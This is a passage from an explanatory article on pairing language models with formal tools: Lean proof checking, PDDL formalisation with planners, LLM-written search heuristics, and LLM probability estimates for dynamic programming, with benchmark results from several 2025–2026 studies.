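| Writes a search heuristic | Searches with its help | Faulty plans | Slow searches |
| Estimates probabilities | Computes the best action | Choices that don't fit the estimates | Bad estimates, missing states or actions |

All four depend on a formal description of the problem. A person usually supplies it in the first and third, but the language model writes it in the second. An error in that description can make the result wrong even if the program then works correctly.

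### Proposing and checking

Mathematics suits the first division best. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. An AI system can therefore try as many proofs as its budget allows, because Lean rejects the invalid ones. As with validated plans, an accepted proof is valid, but the system may not find a proof even when one exists.

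In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

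A reader who has run the checker on one of those 325 or so manuscripts mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. Someone has to check the other 400 line by line, and a wrong sign is easy to miss. Lean would reject an unjustified sign change in a calculation, but it would not catch a wrong sign in the formal statement, because it would then be checking a correct proof of a different theorem. A manuscript can also contain a sign error that its proof code does not. The three withdrawals in a day set a minimum for the number of errors in the collection but don't establish an error rate.

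### Writing the description

In the second division, the language model translates a problem from words into PDDL and a planner solves it. The planner never applies an action whose written preconditions fail. But suppose that the language model describes driving like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (at ?t ?from)
  :effect       (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
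```

The description omits the condition that a road connects the two cities. If the truck has to deliver its package to London and then return to Paris, the planner will produce a plan to load the package, drive to London, unload it and drive back. A validator that uses the same description will accept this plan. But the original example has no road from London to Paris, so the real truck can't make the return trip. With the correct description, the planner would have reported that no plan exists.

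By contrast, leaving out a fact that an action needs removes options. If the language model keeps the condition but omits the road from Paris to London, the planner finds no plan, and the user can see that something is wrong. A missing precondition is harder to notice because it adds options that don't exist, which tends not to produce an error message.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, measured how often such mistakes matter by running the finished plans in a simulator with the correct rules. Their system, released in August 2026, starts from a short description in words that names the actions and objects and gives the starting situation and the goal. The language model must work out the actions' preconditions and effects itself. After writing the PDDL files, it can check the syntax, run a planner, or ask a second copy of the language model whether the plan makes sense.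 It can take up to 50 such steps.

The test had 106 tasks from four domains: lifts, satellites, the Tower of Hanoi and a new one in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. Every system in this comparison used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan failed in simulator | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| NL2Plan, an older formaliser | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
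| VML_PDDL, an older formaliser | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct planning, chain of thought | – | – | 27 | 79 |
| Direct planning, self-correction | – | – | 32 | 74 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the tasks. Direct planning solved 74.5% with a chain of thought and 69.8% with self-correction, far more than the 45.3% and 34.9% solved by the older formalisers. The older formalisers failed mostly because they wrote files that the planner could not read. Of the plans they did produce, only 72% worked for NL2Plan and 74% for VML_PDDL. The planner's guarantee was of little use because the descriptions it was given were so often wrong. The exact ranking is uncertain because Laule and colleagues had to adapt the older formalisers and ran each system only once per task.

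PDDLCoder's lead over chain of thought came almost entirely from the satellite tasks, where it solved 34 of 36 and chain of thought solved 20. On the ring tasks, chain of thought solved slightly more, 29 of 30 against 28. Chain of thought solved no task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task in the test. Formalising a problem first seems to help mainly when the problem is large.

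All nine plans that failed in the simulator reached the goal in PDDLCoder's own description. One or two of the failures may have come from converting the plan to the simulator's format, a step that spoiled 2 of 106 correct plans in a separate test. A missing rule is the more typical cause. In the ring tasks, language models often left out the rule that the arm can't move a ring while another lies on top of it, the same kind of mistake as the missing road condition.

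The second copy of the language model caught many of these mistakes because it compared the plan with the original words and wasn't given the PDDL files. Without it, PDDLCoder solved 12 of the 30 ring tasks, and the number of plans that failed in the simulator rose from 9 to 28 across the test. This check doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct, and its quality depends on the language model. With Gemma 4 31B in place of DeepSeek, 31 plans failed in the simulator.

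### Feedback from the planner

Checking takes less work when it uses only the planner's error messages. In the experiments reported in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (June 2026), the language model received a correct domain file and wrote only the task file, so it could omit a fact or a goal but not a precondition. If the planner failed, the language model received the error report and tried again, up to five times.

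| Readable task files that the planner could solve | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 9.7% | 24.8% | 37.5% |
| After fine-tuning on correct files | 80.1% | 77.2% | 29.7% |
| With planner feedback as well | 80.7% | 78.9% | 37.6% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain for the two smaller language models, and feedback added less than two points. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and feedback only brought it back to its original level.

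The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, even if the task file is wrong. If a file lists only one of two packages in its goal, for example, the planner solves it at the first attempt and the language model gets no feedback. The researchers therefore also compared each plan with one for the correct file, which a user with a new problem would not have. On this stricter test, Llama's score rose from 10.9% to 81.2% with both fine-tuning and feedback, so most of the improvement was real.

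*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, June 2026) describes HALO, a system that uses a trained network to manage the repairs. HALO has 21 repair routines, such as removing invented facts, correcting object types or reordering the steps of a plan. An orchestrator looks at the current files and error messages to pick each routine. Earlier systems asked a large language model to make every choice. HALO instead uses Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 12,000 to 15,000 choices from runs that ended in a valid plan, along with three fixed rules for the obvious cases. The orchestrator is therefore a supervised reasoner, although other language models still write most of the repairs.

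On the PlanBench tasks, HALO succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini chose the repairs and 97.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did. On scheduling problems, the success rates were 88.8% with HALO, 51.5% with GPT-5-mini and 91.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing the repairs cost about 0.4 cents per task with HALO and between 6 and 22 cents with the other two.

The researchers then left four of the eleven domains out of training. Success in those domains was up to about 5 points lower on PlanBench tasks and 8 points lower on other classical planning tasks. The largest drops were in two domains with disguised names, whose vocabulary was least like the training data. These drops were mild compared with those of the networks of Belcamino and colleagues, which wrote whole plans and solved nothing in new domains. HALO's network only has to choose a sensible repair, and the planner still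 does the search.

HALO's success rates probably overestimate how many plans would work outside the system. Mangannavar and colleagues count a success when the validator accepts the plan under the PDDL files that the system itself wrote. By that measure, PDDLCoder would have scored about 98% instead of 89.6%, and NL2Plan 63% instead of 45.3%.

Training on runs that passed this test can also reward the wrong repairs. One of HALO's routines adds starting facts that seem missing. The researchers instruct it to add only facts that must be true, but also to consider whether a connection from A to B implies one from B to A. In the truck example, the routine could add a road from London to Paris and make an impossible task solvable.

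### Writing the heuristic

The third division avoids this risk by leaving the description unchanged. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (NeurIPS, 2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics, Python functions that estimate how many steps remain to the goal. The prompt contained the PDDL domain file, two example tasks and finished heuristics for two other domains. For each domain, a language model wrote 25 candidates. A program tried them all on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most.

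The planner then used this function in a greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. If the function wrongly gives a lower estimate for driving off without the package, the planner explores that route first, fails to reach the goal and goes back to loading. As with FF, a bad estimate can waste time or lengthen the plan but can't make it invalid.

The test had 720 new tasks, many of them much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, for example, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488.

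| Heuristic | Planner written in | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 373 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Trained for each domain | C++ | 371 |

The result is more striking because Python programs run much more slowly than C++ ones. According to Corrêa and colleagues' conference slides, DeepSeek-R1 apparently solved only 174 of the tasks on its own. Its 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total.

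DeepSeek's function did especially well in Spanner, where it solved 70 of 90 tasks and each standard heuristic solved 30. It assigns each loose nut the nearest unused spanner, unlike estimates that let one spanner tighten every nut. It also adds a large penalty if the spanners run out, so leaving a needed one behind gives a much higher estimate. In Floortile, DeepSeek's function solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10.

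The approach also works for planning tasks whose descriptions include procedures for splitting large jobs into smaller ones. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues chose one language model and one search method per domain in advance and solved 143 of 180 tasks. Two standard heuristics solved 132 and 130 in the same planner, but PANDA, the strongest existing planner for such tasks, solved 153 with its best heuristic. The figure of 143 is somewhat generous because it counts a task as solved if any of the chosen language model's heuristics solved it.

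Meneguzzi and colleagues had to reject 365 of the 928 generated heuristics before the search began, mostly because the code did not fit the planner's interface. These failures do little harm because a program detects them automatically. A less obvious problem occurs when a heuristic wrongly gives a state an infinite estimate, which means that the goal cannot be reached from that state. A planner that discards such states can miss a solution and is then no longer complete, but the planner in this study never discards a state for that reason. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the use of generated heuristics to tasks that are hard to write in PDDL by describing them in the programming language Rust.

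### Estimating the probabilities

When outcomes depend on chance, a language model can supply the probabilities and dynamic programming can choose the actions. Vatsa and Eiers tested this in October 2026 with a simulated coding agent, in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*. The simulation had 46 states, and each move took a certain number of minutes. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could calculate the expected time of any policy exactly.

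| How the moves were chosen | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Dynamic programming, true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Dynamic programming, language model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Language model, quick judgement | 32.96 |

The language model read a one-page description of the task and estimated all the probabilities at once. The policy based on its estimates was exactly as good as the one based on the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves itself, tasks took 8% to 10% longer, and its choices matched the best policy in only 54% to 59% of the states. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2.

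Vatsa and Eiers give several reasons for caution. Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and also made the estimates, so the simulation and the estimates may share assumptions that would not hold in a real workplace. The researchers also designed the list of states to contain everything the decision required, and making such a list is often the hardest part of describing a real problem. The reasoned choices came from Claude Opus 5 and the estimates from the newer Claude Opus 5.5, so the 2.27-minute gap may be too large. The quick judgements came from the newer model, but without reasoning.

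As in the alarm example, the estimates only had to be accurate enough to give the right decision. Another of their examples shows how inaccurate an estimate can be without changing the decision. A software test has failed, and the probability that the failure is a real fault is b. Ignoring it loses two hours of work if the fault is real. Undoing the latest change loses one hour if it isn't. Asking a person to look takes a quarter of an hour either way. Ignoring the failure loses the least time on average when 2b < 0.25, which means b is below 0.125. Undoing the change loses the least when 1 − b < 0.25, which means b is above 0.75. Asking a person is best for any b between those two values.

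An estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 therefore makes no difference, since a person should look in both cases. An estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.7 leads to undoing the change, which loses 18 minutes on average instead of 15. Over many steps, small errors can add up to a much larger loss, as the simulation lemma describes.

The explicit method's advantage disappeared on 169 real test failures from the software company Mozilla. The controller cost $14.16 per failure, while a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no reason here to prefer the more elaborate method for these failures.

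### Carrying out the policy

The customer support agent described at the start, which Vatsa and Eiers call a Bellman language model, shows whether a program should also carry out the policy. Its job is to find out why a customer's phone can't send picture messages. On 114 test tasks, the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B gave these results:

| | Tasks solved | Language model calls per conversation |
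|---|---|---|
| Alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| With the policy as a checklist in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| With the checklist and the wording of every message | 99 | 19.4 |
| With a controller that carries out the policy | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller without any language model | 90 | 0 |

In 76 of the 83 tasks that Qwen failed when working alone, it handed the customer to a human while there were still things to try. The controller never omits a check and blocks most premature handovers. Claude Opus 5.5 made few such mistakes and solved 111 tasks alone. Adding the controller raised that only to 113, but cut Claude's calls from 17 per conversation to fewer than one.

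Little of this improvement came from optimising the order of the checks. The controller and Qwen still solved 97 tasks with the checks in random order, and they solved 103 with the order in the company's manual, one more than with the computed order. The benefit came from doing every check, which a hand-written list could also ensure. Optimisation mattered more in a stock-ordering test, where the computed policy scored 0.625 and the best published method scored 0.538.

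The approach also requires recurring decisions. The controller helped little when the agent had to fix bugs in SymPy, a mathematics program. Most of that work was writing new code, so the controller could have supplied at most 22% of the agent's turns.

### Decisions without a checker

Most everyday decisions have no equivalent of Lean to check them. A proof can be judged from the mathematical statement alone, but a delivery plan also depends on facts such as whether the road is open, which no program can establish from the plan's text. People have to write the description and compare it with the world. Mangannavar and colleagues point out that most systems in which language models use tools have no formal verifier, so their developers rely on user satisfaction, later results or another language model's opinion.

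Checking decisions against later results is slow when chance affects those results. In the alarm example, a repair saves 80 on the one machine in three that has a fault and wastes 20 on the others, so the average saving is 13.3 with a standard deviation of 47. The operator would need records of about 50 alarms before the average saving was likely to be two standard errors above zero. There is no such record for a decision that comes up once, such as whether to accept a job.

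People also disagree about what counts as a good result, or discover what they want only when they see the options. A program can check that a holiday plan stays within the budget and that no two bookings overlap, but not that the family will enjoy it. When parts of a decision are easy to write down, checking them still removes some errors, but a person has to judge the rest.
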